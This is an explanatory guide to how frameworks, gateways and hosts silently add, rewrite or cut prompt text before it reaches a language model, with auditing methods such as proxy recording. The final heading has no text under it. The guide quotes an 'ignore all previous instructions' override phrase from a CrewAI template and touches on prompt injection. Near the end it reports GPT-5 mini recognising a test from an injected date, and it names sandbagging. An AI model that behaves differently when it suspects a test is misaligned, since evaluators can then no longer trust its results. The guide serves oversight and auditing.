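# Hidden prompt changes between AI applications and their models, and how to audit them

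## What a model receives, and who can change it on the way

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies build products on these models, such as coding assistants and help desks for online shops. An organization that provides one of these products to its staff or customers is called the deployer. Each time the product needs an answer, its software sends the model a request over the internet. The request contains the user's question, instructions on how the model should behave, the conversation so far and, often, a list of other programs the model can call.

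Software from several companies may handle that request before it reaches the model, and any of those companies can alter it. A hidden modification is any addition, rewriting or removal of model input that the deployer or an auditor cannot see in ordinary use, whether or not it is documented. Many known cases are mundane, such as adding today's date, adding a preference for plain formatting, or dropping the early part of a long conversation. They still matter to anyone who has to explain a system's behavior, because the model may have received a different prompt from the one in the deployer's files.

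### Tokens, messages and roles

Models process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's family of models, gives a rule of thumb of three or four English characters per token. Providers bill by the token and usually report the number of input tokens with each response. This count is one of the few facts the sender gets back about the model's actual input. If it differs from the count the sender's messages should produce, the difference (the token-count offset) is a clue that the input changed on the way.

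An application sends messages rather than tokens. Each message has content and a role, which labels its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, has five roles: "system" for messages that OpenAI adds, "developer" for messages from whoever built the application, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "tool" for the output of programs such as a web search. Elsewhere, "system" usually labels the deployer's instructions, which causes confusion. In either usage, a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message and that model developers train models to prioritize.

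A chat template then turns the list of messages into the single string of tokens that the model reads, with control tokens to mark where each message starts or stops. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes two chat models that were built on the same base but use different markers for the user's turn. The wrong markers would make either model perform drastically worse. Some templates also add text that isn't in the messages. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), Qwen-2.5 came with a default system prompt that gave the model's name and maker and described it as a helpful assistant, and Qwen-3 dropped this prompt.

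Finally, the model receives tool descriptions. A developer who wants a model to look up orders gives it the tool's name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a specification of the inputs. Anthropic's *Define tools* says detailed descriptions are by far the biggest factor in how well tools work, so editing a description can change behavior as surely as editing the instructions. Outside software reaches Anthropic's Claude models through an interface called the API. When a developer supplies tools, according to the same page, the API builds a new system prompt that contains a sentence about tools, formatting rules, the tool definitions, and the deployer's own system prompt, in that order.

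The complete input after every such change, including messages, tool descriptions and settings, is the final request.

### One question on its way to the model

Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop types, "Can I return boots I've worn once?" The shop's developer has written a short system prompt telling the model to be polite, discuss only orders and returns, and follow the returns policy. This arrangement is ordinary. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) starts from a similar customer-service chatbot, in which one organization provides the model, another hosts it, and a client developer adds safety filters and specialist knowledge.

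The shop's code first sends the question to an orchestration framework, a software library such as LangChain or CrewAI that assembles prompts and runs model and tool calls in sequence. The framework might add the returns policy, a description of an order-lookup tool and a few lines on how to call it. It also attaches the earlier conversation, since most models don't store anything between requests. Everything around the model that turns it into a product, including prompts, tools, memory handling and settings, is called the harness. If the shop runs the harness on its own servers, its engineers can read and change every word at this stage, if they know where to look. If the shop had bought the chatbot ready-made, the vendor would have that access instead, and the shop might have only a text box for its instructions.

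The next stop is a gateway, a service that receives model requests and forwards them to one or more providers. Shops use gateways so that they need only one account and get one bill. A relay is a third-party gateway that resells access. The gateway's operator can read the messages, edit them, cut them or send them to a different model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the route, the model chosen and the settings applied as invisible to the shop. The operator, in turn, receives the finished messages without the code that produced them, and it cannot see what happens after it passes them on.

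The host is the last in the chain. It is the company or server that runs the model and returns its output, and it may not be the company that trained the model. The host applies the chat template, fills in settings the shop left blank, and can add a message of its own. OpenAI states in its Model Spec that it may insert system messages, and that developers may not know these messages exist or what they contain. The host therefore has the whole string, but it cannot tell which sentences the shop wrote and which the framework or the gateway added, because they all arrive as one customer's request.

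The person with the boots sees one question and one answer.

### What can happen to the text

The shop's framework added text when it pasted in the returns policy. Additions extend what a model can do more than any other kind of change, and most are made for a good reason.

Rewriting replaces wording, supposedly without changing the meaning, as when software rephrases or translates a customer's question. It can also happen by accident when text is encoded. Hugging Face notes that older Qwen templates converted the inputs of past tool calls into a data format even if they were already in it, which risked filling them with stray escape characters.

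Most removal is either truncation, which cuts text out, or summarization, which replaces it with a shorter account and so also rewrites it. ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long for the model, favoring the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts are kept. Lin and colleagues use "silent truncation" more narrowly, for a gateway dropping part of the history or the reply because of its own undisclosed limit, which is lower than the model's. If the shoe shop's customer mentioned twenty messages ago that the boots arrived with a split sole, and that message is cut, the model will answer as though this were an ordinary return, and nothing in the shop's own code will look wrong.

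Whoever handles a request on the way can also leave the text unchanged and change the model or its settings, such as how random its word choice is, how long it may write, and how much it reasons first. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of resellers that found one serving GLM-4-9B, a small open model, under the name GPT-5. Swapping the model is not strictly a change to the input, but it belongs here because the deployer sees the same symptom, a system that behaves differently from the one it tested.

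In practice, these operations overlap. For example, the setting that turns off reasoning in Qwen-3 works by having the template insert an empty reasoning block into the text. From outside, the operations can be impossible to tell apart. Lin and colleagues ran a 25-turn conversation five times with each model on ten commercial gateways, giving an identity and a preference early on and asking for both at the end. Through OpenAI's own service, GPT-4o recalled them at every checkpoint in all five runs. Through one gateway, it passed the second-to-last checkpoint in only one of five runs and the last in two. Either a weaker model or a truncated history could explain that result, and the test could not distinguish between them.

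Neumann and Singh instead sort changes by purpose: adding information, steering behavior, personalizing, restricting, and formatting. Their scheme suits a survey of a whole system and also covers training. For tracing a single request, sorting changes by what happened to the text is more practical, because two versions can be compared directly.

### Kinds of hiddenness

Some changes are hidden because nobody has documented them. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, with no other input, and got the right answer (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025). A model cannot know the current date from its training, so the date must have been added to its input. When Willison added a system prompt asking for French, the model gave the date in French, which showed that his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Another user extracted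 what looked like the full text, including a low default for wordiness, though Willison could not confirm it. Willison asked only for official documentation of whatever goes into the model. An angrier post by a developer on OpenAI's forum, *TO OPENAI*, quotes a line from the injected message telling the model to avoid Markdown and tables unless asked, and complains of damage to applications. The Model Spec discloses that such messages are possible, but developers had to discover their contents themselves.

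Other changes are documented, but few people notice them. When a request includes tools, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that enables tool use. For Claude Opus 5.5, this prompt is 286 tokens long. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the figure under "Pricing", where a developer investigating odd behavior might not think to look. An auditor who detected these tokens from outside would not have found anything improper.

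Some companies also keep instructions secret deliberately. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service has suggested deployers tell the model to decline to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". Companies have reasons for this, some of them decent. Neumann and Singh concede that publishing safety instructions could help attackers write prompts that defeat them. But secrecy also makes the most obvious test, asking the model what its instructions are, unreliable whatever it answers.

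Malicious tampering means altering a request or substituting the model in order to cheat or harm someone. Examples are a reseller who charges for an expensive model and serves a cheap one, or an intruder who edits prompts inside a gateway. The evidence usually does not prove malicious tampering. At one gateway that Lin and colleagues tested, their classifier attributed only 13% of the responses sold as GPT-5 to GPT-5, compared with 97% through the official service. They found no disclosure of such practices in the gateways' documents. These findings are good evidence of an undisclosed difference and fairly good evidence of substitution, but they do not show whether the operator meant to defraud anyone, saved money without thinking much about it, or misconfigured a routing rule.

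People often confuse hidden prompt changes with prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in content that the model will read as part of its work, such as a web page, an email or a product review. That text reaches the model as data. Under OpenAI's intended rule, tool output and quoted or untrusted text carry no authority, so the model should ignore any commands in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. A hidden change by a framework, gateway or host can instead arrive in the messages the model is supposed to obey, so training a model to resist prompt injection does little against it. If the shop keeps a record of what its tools returned, it can often find an injected command there, but it won't find the host's added sentence, which was never on its machines.

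### Who outranks whom

In OpenAI's order of authority, fixed "root" rules come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages, guidelines that context alone can override, and finally tool output. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) simplifies this to hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues rank the foundation model developer first, then the deployer, then the user. OpenAI says its models do not yet follow the specification fully, so its ranking describes intended behavior.

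Instructions the shoe shop cannot see may therefore take priority over the ones it wrote. This won't necessarily happen in every case, since the extracted GPT-5 message included an instruction to defer to developers on the length of answers. But the shop cannot word its own prompt to account for an instruction it doesn't know about.

Text also gets its authority from the message it appears in, regardless of who wrote it. If a gateway appends a sentence to the shop's system prompt, that sentence has the same authority as the shop's own instructions. The application sets the role labels, and developers can send "assistant" messages that the model never produced. The model cannot independently check who wrote the text or whether the labels are accurate.

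Neumann, Zafar and colleagues call the result a supply chain of prompts. Each party adds its layer and typically sees only that layer, and depending on the chain, no single party may be well placed to understand the complete set of instructions. The host must have the whole string to run the model, but usually no one has both the string and the history of how it was assembled. Neumann and Singh argue that open models don't solve this, because an auditor can inspect the model's weights and still know nothing about the wrapper around it. The position of the text also matters. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues found that the same demographic detail biased models' answers differently in a system prompt than in a user's message.

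### What an auditor has to establish

An auditor first establishes what was sent in the final request. The shop's prompt file only approximates that request. A better source is a trace, a stored record of the steps of one run, including the inputs and outputs of each model and tool call. However, a trace made on the shop's servers doesn't record what happens to the request after it leaves them.

Finding the cause of the behavior is harder, since a suspicious sentence in the final request may have had no effect. The standard check is an ablation, which removes one component, such as a line of the prompt, and measures what changes. This is difficult when several components produce the behavior in combination. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate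 service classifies the case as a crisis, the model responds to a crisis, and a formal report goes on file. Every component did roughly what its maker intended. Neumann and Singh warn that an audit of the finished product might capture that something happened without showing why.

Sending the same request again is weak evidence of what the model received the first time, because the layers beyond the deployer's control may have changed since. A later post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, gives a longer injected message for GPT-5.2, with new lines on tone and emojis. Even without such a revision, a hidden prompt that contains the current date changes every day.

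## Seeing what your own framework and tools add

Deployers can most easily determine the part of the final request that their own machines produce. Even this takes some effort, because frameworks exist partly to spare developers from writing prompts. In *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt*, Husain (2024) described often having trouble getting the final prompt out of such tools.

### Source, printout or recording

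Engineers can recover the request by reading the templates in the framework's source code, printing the prompt after the framework assembles it, or recording the request as it goes out over the network.

A template is fixed text with blanks for the developer's words. Reading templates is the best way to find text that the framework rarely sends. CrewAI, a framework for running teams of agents (models that work through a task in several steps, usually with tools), keeps most of its templates in one file. Manohar reprints an undated copy in *Build an agentic framework with CrewAI memory, i18n, and IBM watsonx.ai*. One of the error messages contains an instruction to "ignore all previous instructions", stop using tools and give a best final answer. It seems to be meant for an agent that fails to finish. A developer could test an agent for weeks without triggering this message, but if it is sent,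 it also cancels the deployer's instructions.

But a template file doesn't show which pieces the framework used in a particular run or what text the program adds elsewhere in its code. The copy in the public repository may also be newer than the one on the shop's server.

A developer can print the assembled prompt with a few lines of code and see where their own words appear in it. The printout leaves out anything the framework adds later, such as tool results, saved memories and error messages.

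A network recording captures the whole request, including tool descriptions and settings, and shows how many requests the framework made. But it covers only the recorded runs, and it doesn't show what happens to a request after it leaves the deployer's network. It is usually best to record first, then search the source code for any unfamiliar sentence to find out when the framework sends it.

### What CrewAI adds to a small agent

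A CrewAI developer describes an agent by writing a role, a goal and a backstory. CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts* warns, under the heading "Production Transparency Issue", that the framework adds default instructions developers might not know about.

One of CrewAI's own software tests shows how much CrewAI adds. Glama's *test disabling cache for agent* reproduces that test's network traffic, recorded on March 31, 2025. The agent's three fields held placeholder text, and its only tool multiplied two numbers. The table compares the developer's words with the request. The middle column comes from the template file that Manohar reprints, and the right-hand column comes from the recording.

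| The developer writes | Sent without tools | Sent with one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Role "test role", backstory "test backstory", goal "test goal" | "You are test role. test backstory", then "Your personal goal is: test goal" | The same |
| A multiplication tool | (no tool) | The tool's name, arguments and description, and an order never to make up other tools |
| Nothing | A layout with a Thought and a Final Answer, then "I MUST use these formats, my job depends on it!" | A longer layout with a Thought, an Action, an Action Input, an Observation and a Final Answer |
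| Task: "What is 2 times 6?" | The task, then "This is VERY important to you" and "your job depends on it!" | The same |
| Expected output: "The result of the multiplication." | The expected output, then a demand for "the actual complete content" and "not a summary" | The same |

The developer wrote fewer than thirty words, but OpenAI's service counted 294 input tokens. The fixed instructions in the template file are 107 words (roughly 140 tokens) for an agent with tools and 54 words (roughly 65 tokens) for an agent without them. In both cases, the text around the task and the expected output adds 48 words.

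The recording also shows that CrewAI added a setting the developer didn't choose, which makes the service stop the model as soon as it writes "Observation:". The model therefore names a tool and its input, then stops. CrewAI runs the tool, adds the real result and sends everything back in a second request, which came to 337 tokens in this test. In that request the result, 12, appears in two messages labeled "assistant", as if the model had written it. OpenAI intends tool output to have no authority, but that rule depends on the label. An auditor who searched this request for a message labeled "tool" would not find one.

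These details apply to one version and one model. In version 1.14.5, in May 2026, CrewAI changed the default program its agents use to run tasks, although its documentation still included the same injected lines that September. The tool instructions may also depend on the model. In *Bug in tool invocation for native function calling with Anthropic/Claude*, a forum user reports a fault in how version 1.9.3 handled Claude's built-in format for calling tools. With a built-in format, the tool descriptions go in their own part of the request, so the framework has less need for a written layout. An engineer should make a new recording with the installed version and the model in use.

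CrewAI also gives developers code for printing the prompt, but the code doesn't print exactly what the model will receive, although CrewAI says it does. The code passes the agent to the prompt generator but not the task, then prints the task description and expected output separately, as the developer typed them. The printout would therefore omit the demand for complete content instead of a summary, which CrewAI adds to the expected output.

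A forum user encountered that sentence in June 2025. In *CrewAI Slices, Prompts and Control*, the user describes replacing CrewAI's templates with the shortest ones that would work, in order to control everything the model received. To check the result, the user wrapped the part of CrewAI that calls the model in a small piece of code that saved each list of messages. Most of the default text was gone, but the demand for complete content was still there, even though the user had deleted it from the template file. The user guessed that another part of the program was putting it back.

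The log has a second oddity that the post doesn't mention. Its last message is the model's own reply, "END", which can't have been in the request that produced it. The wrapper saved a reference to the message list instead of a copy, so CrewAI probably added the reply to the same list afterwards. Unlike a recording of the network traffic, a log made inside a running program can change in this way after the request is sent.

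### Recording the traffic through a local proxy

A proxy is a program that passes network traffic along and can keep a copy. Husain's method uses mitmproxy, which is free and works with any framework, so the engineer doesn't have to learn how each one assembles its prompts. Requests to model providers are encrypted. To read them, the engineer installs a certificate that makes the computer trust the proxy as if it were the provider. The steps, for a program written in Python, are these:

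1. Install mitmproxy and run the command `mitmweb`. The proxy listens on port 8080 of the local machine and opens a browser page that lists the traffic.
2. In the computer's network settings, temporarily send all web traffic through that port.
3. Visit mitmproxy's certificate page, install the certificate and note where the file is.
4. Open any secure website and check that the visit appears in the list.
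5. Turn the network setting off again, so that other programs don't clutter the recording.
6. At the top of the Python program, set the environment variable `HTTPS_PROXY` to the proxy's address. Set `SSL_CERT_FILE` and `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` to the location of the certificate file. These must come before any code that contacts a model.
7. Send a harmless test request, and then run the agent.
8. Open each request to the model provider and read all of it, including the tool descriptions and settings.

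The engineer should do this on a test machine and remove the certificate afterwards, because anyone who obtained the proxy's private key could read that machine's traffic. The recordings also need protection, since they contain access keys and may contain customers' messages. The proxy doesn't record traffic from a program that ignores the proxy settings, so an empty list doesn't prove that the program sent nothing.

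You can also record requests from inside the program, without a certificate. In January 2024, Willison attached a logging function to HTTPX, the library that OpenAI's Python package uses to send requests, and had the function blank out the access key. This function replaced Willison's earlier logger, which had hooked into a different library and stopped working when OpenAI switched to HTTPX.

For a closed product, recording requests may be the only practical choice. Anthropic had decided not to publish the prompts for Claude Code, its coding agent. In *claude-trace*, Willison (2025) tried a tool by Mario Zechner that records Claude Code's requests. The recording included the full tool descriptions, one of which contained an instruction that a helper agent's results "should generally be trusted". An auditor with only the system prompt would not have seen that instruction.

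Husain's own recordings, from February 2024, are now mostly of historical interest. They covered examples from five libraries:

- Guardrails, which checks the structure of a model's output, turned a one-line question about choosing a pet into a long prompt with a description of the required fields, formatting rules and three worked examples. When the reply came back incomplete, it sent a second request asking the model to repair it.
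- Guidance, which mixes prompts with program code, made seven requests to produce a plan for reading more books. Five of them asked separately for an idea, and three of the five ideas were identical. Husain noted that the example's code made the repeated requests plain.
- An experimental feature of LangChain made four requests to solve a puzzle whose answer was to fill the smaller of two jugs. The final answer began by filling the larger one. One of the prompts contained a typing error, which made Husain doubt that anyone had tested it.
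- Instructor, which extracts structured data, sent one request that looked just as Husain would have written it by hand. Its validation feature was more intrusive, with three requests and a system prompt of its own.
- DSPy, which searches automatically for prompts that score well on a test, ran for more than half an hour and made hundreds of requests. Husain had seen no warning of this.

DSPy also had a built-in command for showing recent prompts. Husain compared its output with the last few requests in the recording, and they matched. Once an engineer has used a proxy to confirm a framework's own printout, they can rely on the printout for everyday work until the next upgrade.

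These five results may not describe what the libraries send today. Toolmakers have since become more open about the text they add, as CrewAI's warning shows, but the amount has not obviously shrunk. Husain found that LangChain's core library generally didn't hide prompts, but LangChain now also offers a complete harness designed to add them.

### Deep Agents and its profiles

The harness is called Deep Agents, and it is for agents that work through long tasks with files and helper agents. A developer can create one by naming a model and nothing else. Deep Agents then passes each request through a series of components called middleware, which can add, rewrite or remove parts of it. LangChain lists fourteen positions in a fixed order, some of which stay empty unless the developer turns a feature on. These are the ones that matter most for what the model receives:

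| Position | Middleware | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File system | Adds tools for reading and writing files |
| 2 | Subagents | Adds a tool for giving tasks to helper agents |
| 3 | Summarization | Condenses the message history when a conversation grows long |
| 4 | Tool-call repair | Fixes unfinished or malformed tool calls in the history |
| 6 | The developer's own middleware | Whatever the developer has programmed |
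| 7 | Profile extras | Adds middleware specific to the model or its provider |
| 8 | Skills | Adds a catalog of instruction files that the agent can open |
| 10 | Memory | Adds the contents of files the developer has chosen as memory |
| 12 | Unsupported content | Replaces images and other media the model can't handle with placeholder text |
| 14 | Tool filter | Removes tools that the model's profile excludes |

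Several of these could affect the shoe shop. If a customer sends a photograph of the split sole and the model can't read images, the model gets a line of text instead of the photograph. If the conversation runs long, the model gets a summary of the complaint, and the developer can have a different model write that summary. In both cases, the shop's database would still hold the original.

The order also affects logging. A developer's own logging component would normally be in position 6, so it would log the request before Deep Agents had added the memory files, replaced the photograph or removed any tools. The log would look complete but would not match what the model received. A proxy avoids this problem. LangChain's tracing service can too, because it records the model calls themselves, even though the built-in middleware hides its own inputs from the trace by default.

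Harness profiles are sets of changes for a particular model or provider. According to LangChain, a profile can add instructions, rewrite tool descriptions, remove tools and insert middleware. Deep Agents applies it whenever the developer selects a matching model, with no change to the developer's code. In the assembled prompt, the developer's system prompt comes first, then any base instructions from the profile, then a suffix.

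Trivedy and Daugherty (2026) introduced these profiles on LangChain's behalf in *Tuning Deep Agents to Work Well with Different Models* and printed some of the text. The profile for OpenAI's Codex models contains the sentence "Before any tool call, decide ALL files and resources you will need." It also replaces the file-editing tool with one called `apply_patch` and renames the tool for running commands. The profile for Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't change the tools but adds instructions to reflect on tool results before the next step and to "Run tests before claiming they pass."

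Those lines are sensible and would rarely bother anyone, but others could clash with a deployer's wishes. A mid-2026 Chinese walkthrough of the source code, *手撕 LangChain Deep Agents 源码(二)*, prints a longer version of the Codex text, which tells the model to proceed on reasonable assumptions and not to end its turn with clarifying questions unless it is truly blocked. NVIDIA, by contrast, gives a preference for clarifying questions as an example of what a profile might add for its own model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Suppose the shop has told its agent to confirm the order number before starting a return. Changing from one model to the other could change how often the agent asks, and the shop would probably attribute this to the models themselves.

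According to the same walkthrough, helper agents don't inherit the main agent's system prompt, so the shop's rule about discussing only orders and returns wouldn't reach them unless the shop wrote it again. The rewritten rule could still be lost, because LangChain states that a profile's base instructions replace the prompt a developer has written for a helper agent. The built-in profiles mostly add a suffix instead, which leaves the developer's text in place.

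A software package can also register a profile when the program loads, so installing a package may change the prompt even if no one has edited a prompt file. An audit of a Deep Agents system therefore needs a list of installed packages and their versions.

The defaults change too. At the time of the walkthrough, every main agent received general instructions to be concise, to put accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user, and to keep working until the task was finished. According to LangChain's current documentation, the main agent gets no base instructions by default. A deployer who upgraded between those versions would have lost these instructions without changing their own code. That alone might explain why an agent suddenly became wordier or gave up sooner.

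### Instructions outside the system prompt

An auditor who reads only the system prompt of an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK will miss a good deal of the instructions the model receives. The SDK is a kit for building agents on the same harness as Claude Code. When a developer supplies a system prompt, Anthropic states that the SDK sends only that text as the system prompt. The SDK still puts other instructions in the conversation.

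The main source is a file called CLAUDE.md, where programmers write standing instructions for a project, such as how to name files or which tests to run. By default, the SDK looks for one such file in the project's folder and another in the personal settings of whoever is running the program. It leaves the system prompt unchanged and inserts the files' contents into the conversation, after a line telling Claude that these instructions override its default behavior.

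Two employees can run the same code with the same system prompt and get different behavior because one has an extra line in a personal CLAUDE.md file. The same could happen between a developer's laptop and the company's server. The developer can prevent this by passing an empty list for the setting that controls which files the SDK reads.

CLAUDE.md is one of several additions that Anthropic calls system reminders. Others list the available skills and helper agents, prompt Claude to update a neglected task list, or note that a file has changed since Claude last read it. Some instructions are in tool descriptions instead. For example, the description of Claude Code's command-line tool contains rules for saving changes to a code repository, so Claude receives them even when the developer has written a new system prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a company that wants plain messages on its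 saved changes, while Claude Code's rules call for a line crediting Claude as co-author. Claude would receive both instructions.

The SDK also leaves the reminders out of the messages it passes back to the program, so a developer can't find them there. To see them, Anthropic suggests either using the setting `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, which writes every request to a folder, or sending the traffic through a proxy that the developer controls. In the recorded request, a reminder appears between special tags inside a user message or, with some models, as a separate message with the system role.

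The system prompt in the developer's code may not be the one Claude receives. Recent versions of the harness save the system prompt when a session begins and reuse it if someone resumes the session later. If the developer has edited the prompt in the meantime, Claude won't receive the new wording until the harness next condenses the conversation or a new session starts. Keeping the prompt the same lowers costs because the provider can reuse its earlier work on identical text. But an investigator who looks up which prompt was in the code on the day of an incident could get the wrong one.

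### The case for defaults

Frameworks add text for good reasons, the simplest of which is to get replies the program can parse. In CrewAI's older method, the program can find a tool's name in the model's reply only if the model puts it in the expected place. Without the formatting instructions, the agent would write a plausible paragraph about multiplication, and the program wouldn't run the tool. CrewAI says its defaults help keep agents' behavior consistent, but acknowledges that they can interfere with the needs of a specialized product.

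Some evidence also suggests that tailored defaults improve results. Trivedy and Daugherty tested Deep Agents with and without the new profiles on part of tau2-bench, a test of following instructions and using tools over several turns. GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 33% to 53%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 43% to 53%. These are large gains for a change that doesn't alter the model. But the company that makes Deep Agents ran the test, on tasks picked for difficulty, so an ordinary deployment might gain less. Because the Codex profile changed tools and wording together, we can't tell from the test which of its changes helped.

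LangChain and CrewAI also have a fair claim to hiding nothing, because their templates and profiles are in public code and developers can override most of them. If a host adds a sentence on its own servers, developers can't find it by reading code. But public code helps only if someone checks it, and does so again when something changes. A recording from the spring is poor evidence of what an agent received in the fall if the team has since changed models, upgraded the framework, installed a package or edited a CLAUDE.md file.

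## Listing the changes gateways, hosts and model providers make

A local proxy can't show what happens to a request after it leaves the deployer's network, so the auditor has to rely on documentation, operators' disclosures and tests. Documentation is the easiest place to start, and gateway developers in particular publish a lot of it. But it describes a product's default behavior, and the operator may have changed the settings. For each layer, an inventory should record what happens to the request, whether it happens by default, whether it is documented, and who can switch it off.

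### Gateways

A model can handle only so many tokens at once, a limit known as its context window. If a prompt is too long, a gateway can return an error or cut part of it. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models, describes a feature called context compression in *Message Transforms*. The feature removes or shortens messages in the middle of the prompt until the prompt fits. OpenRouter turns it on by default for every endpoint (a model as offered by one host) with a context window of 8,192 tokens or less. On endpoints with larger windows, the developer has to request it, and otherwise an overlong prompt fails with an error.

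OpenRouter cuts from the middle because models attend less to that part of a long text. In the shoe shop's long conversation, it would probably keep the system prompt and the customer's latest question, but it might cut the earlier message about the split sole. If the request failed instead, the error would at least appear in the shop's logs.

When a conversation has too many messages for the model, the same feature removes messages from the middle, keeping equal numbers from the start and the end. Turning compression on also affects which model answers. OpenRouter first looks for models whose context window is at least half the combined size of the prompt and reply. If it finds none, it uses the model with the largest window. A job that needs 10,000 tokens can therefore go to a model with a 5,000-token window. OpenRouter doesn't specify whether it considers only models the developer has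 named, so the shop should save the model name returned with each response.

Developers can turn compression off in the request. OpenRouter used to tell them to send an empty `transforms` list, but now tells them to name the `context-compression` plugin and set `enabled` to false. OpenRouter's developer reference lists `enabled` as true by default, which means that naming the plugin turns it on, not that OpenRouter compresses every request.

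LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that a company can run itself, so the person who configured it may be a colleague. According to LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params*, the gateway by default reports an error if a request contains a setting the chosen model doesn't support. It removes the setting and continues only if someone has set `drop_params` to true, which they can do for one call, one model or the whole gateway.

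OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. If the shop uses a low temperature to keep its answers consistent and then moves to GPT-6 Astra, the first request should fail under LiteLLM's default, and someone would find out why. With `drop_params` on, the chatbot would keep running without the setting.

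Another option, `additional_drop_params`, removes whatever fields the operator lists, including fields inside tool descriptions. One of LiteLLM's examples, for people using Claude Code with Amazon Bedrock, removes the sample inputs from every tool. LiteLLM files this under parameters, but sample inputs can help a model work out how to use a tool, so an auditor should treat their removal as a prompt change.

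Operators can also have LiteLLM compress prompts with a separate program, Headroom, before they reach the model. LiteLLM's *Prompt Compression (Headroom)* recommends making compression optional when introducing it to some users, but one line of configuration, `default_on: true`, applies it to every request. LiteLLM also lets operators show users a different model name from the one the gateway calls. In LiteLLM's fairly harmless example, the user sees GPT-3.5 while the gateway calls a version of the same model with a longer context window.

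Other gateways can add whole messages. Kong's *AI Prompt Decorator Policy* describes a plugin that inserts messages written by the operator at the start or end of a conversation. Kong said one purpose of an earlier version was to guard prompts "so that they aren't visible to users". In Kong's example, the caller sends a system message telling the model that it audits legal documents. The plugin puts another system message, with the same label, in front of the caller's message to tell the model always to respond in French.

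Apache APISIX, another gateway, offers the same function in its *ai-prompt-decorator* plugin. Its example adds a system message before the customer's message and a user message after it, so the customer did not write the last message labeled "user". Both plugins do nothing until an operator configures them. The manuals document the feature, but to see the words it added, an auditor needs the operator's configuration that was in force on the day in question.

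A gateway can also make changes that no manual mentions, because it decrypts each request and opens a new connection to the provider, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper proposes isolating that step inside hardware the customer can verify. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the one large survey of relays, which caught only nine out of 428 inserting malicious tool calls.

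### Chat templates on the host

A host that runs an open model usually starts with the chat template that came with the model, including any text the template adds. Qwen-2.5's template, for example, adds Alibaba's default system prompt only when the messages don't include one.

Meta's template for Llama 3.1 puts two lines at the top of the system message, even if the deployer hasn't written one. The first gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends, as December 2023. The second gives today's date, or July 26, 2024 if the software running the template doesn't supply one. The Llama 3.2 template tries to get the date from the computer's clock before using that fixed date.

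The same model can therefore be given different current dates on two hosts. If the shoe shop's host had left the fixed date in place, the model would receive that date even though the shop's own prompt file contained none. A customer who bought boots in November 2026 would then appear to have bought them more than two years in the future, and the model might get the returns period wrong.

A deployer who runs the model on its own servers can check this in a minute by calling Hugging Face's `apply_chat_template` function with `tokenize` set to false, which returns the finished string as readable text. A deployer who rents the model from a host has to ask which template the host uses. The template is a separate file from the model, so a host can edit it without changing the model's name or version.

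### GPT-5 and the date

Outsiders can't read a closed model's template. When Willison discovered the date in GPT-5's input in August 2025, the only evidence of the hidden text was the model's behavior.

Text that another user had extracted contained a setting of 3 for "oververbosity", a word that hardly anyone would use by chance. To check the text, Willison asked GPT-5 to explain its oververbosity settings, without giving a number, and the model answered that it was at about 3 out of 10. The match is decent corroboration, although a model inventing an answer might also have picked a low number.

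The extracted text also breaks off mid-sentence, after a warning that output may be "displayed". A version with the same date in *TO OPENAI*, the developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, completes the sentence with "in an app that might not support special formatting" and includes a knowledge cutoff missing from the extracted text. The two are probably pieces of one message, so an auditor shouldn't treat either as complete.

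The date was a serious problem for Andon Labs, which tests AI models in simulations. One simulation gave the model the date August 10, 2026. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* (Petersson, 2025) reprints reasoning in which the smaller GPT-5 mini identified a conflict between that date and its "system date" of September 17, 2025, and planned to ask the user whether to simulate the later date. In another excerpt, the model's reasoning was that the simulation seemed simplified, since suppliers would accept payment and deliver after an email.

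A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse (sandbagging). Either way, the test no longer predicts how the model will behave for customers. Petersson's post has excerpts but no counts, and nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the test with the date removed. Models can also recognize a simulation by other signs. Still, the model brought up the date conflict itself, so the date was very likely part of the cause in those runs.

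*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a small comparison that a developer ran in February 2026. The developer was testing a scheduling agent on saved search results, so the date had to stay fixed. The developer told four models to behave as though it were February 6. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 3 models gave that date. GPT-5 mini gave the real date, February 12, with the explanation that it was following the system message over the developer's instruction.

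OpenAI may still have been sending GPT-5.2 a date, despite that model's better result. The longer hidden message that another user posted for the model began by telling it to follow the defaults unless users or developers explicitly overrode them, so it may have had permission to ignore the date. The developer objected that such a test measures how a model resolves conflicting dates, when the task of interest was scheduling.

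### OpenAI's current models

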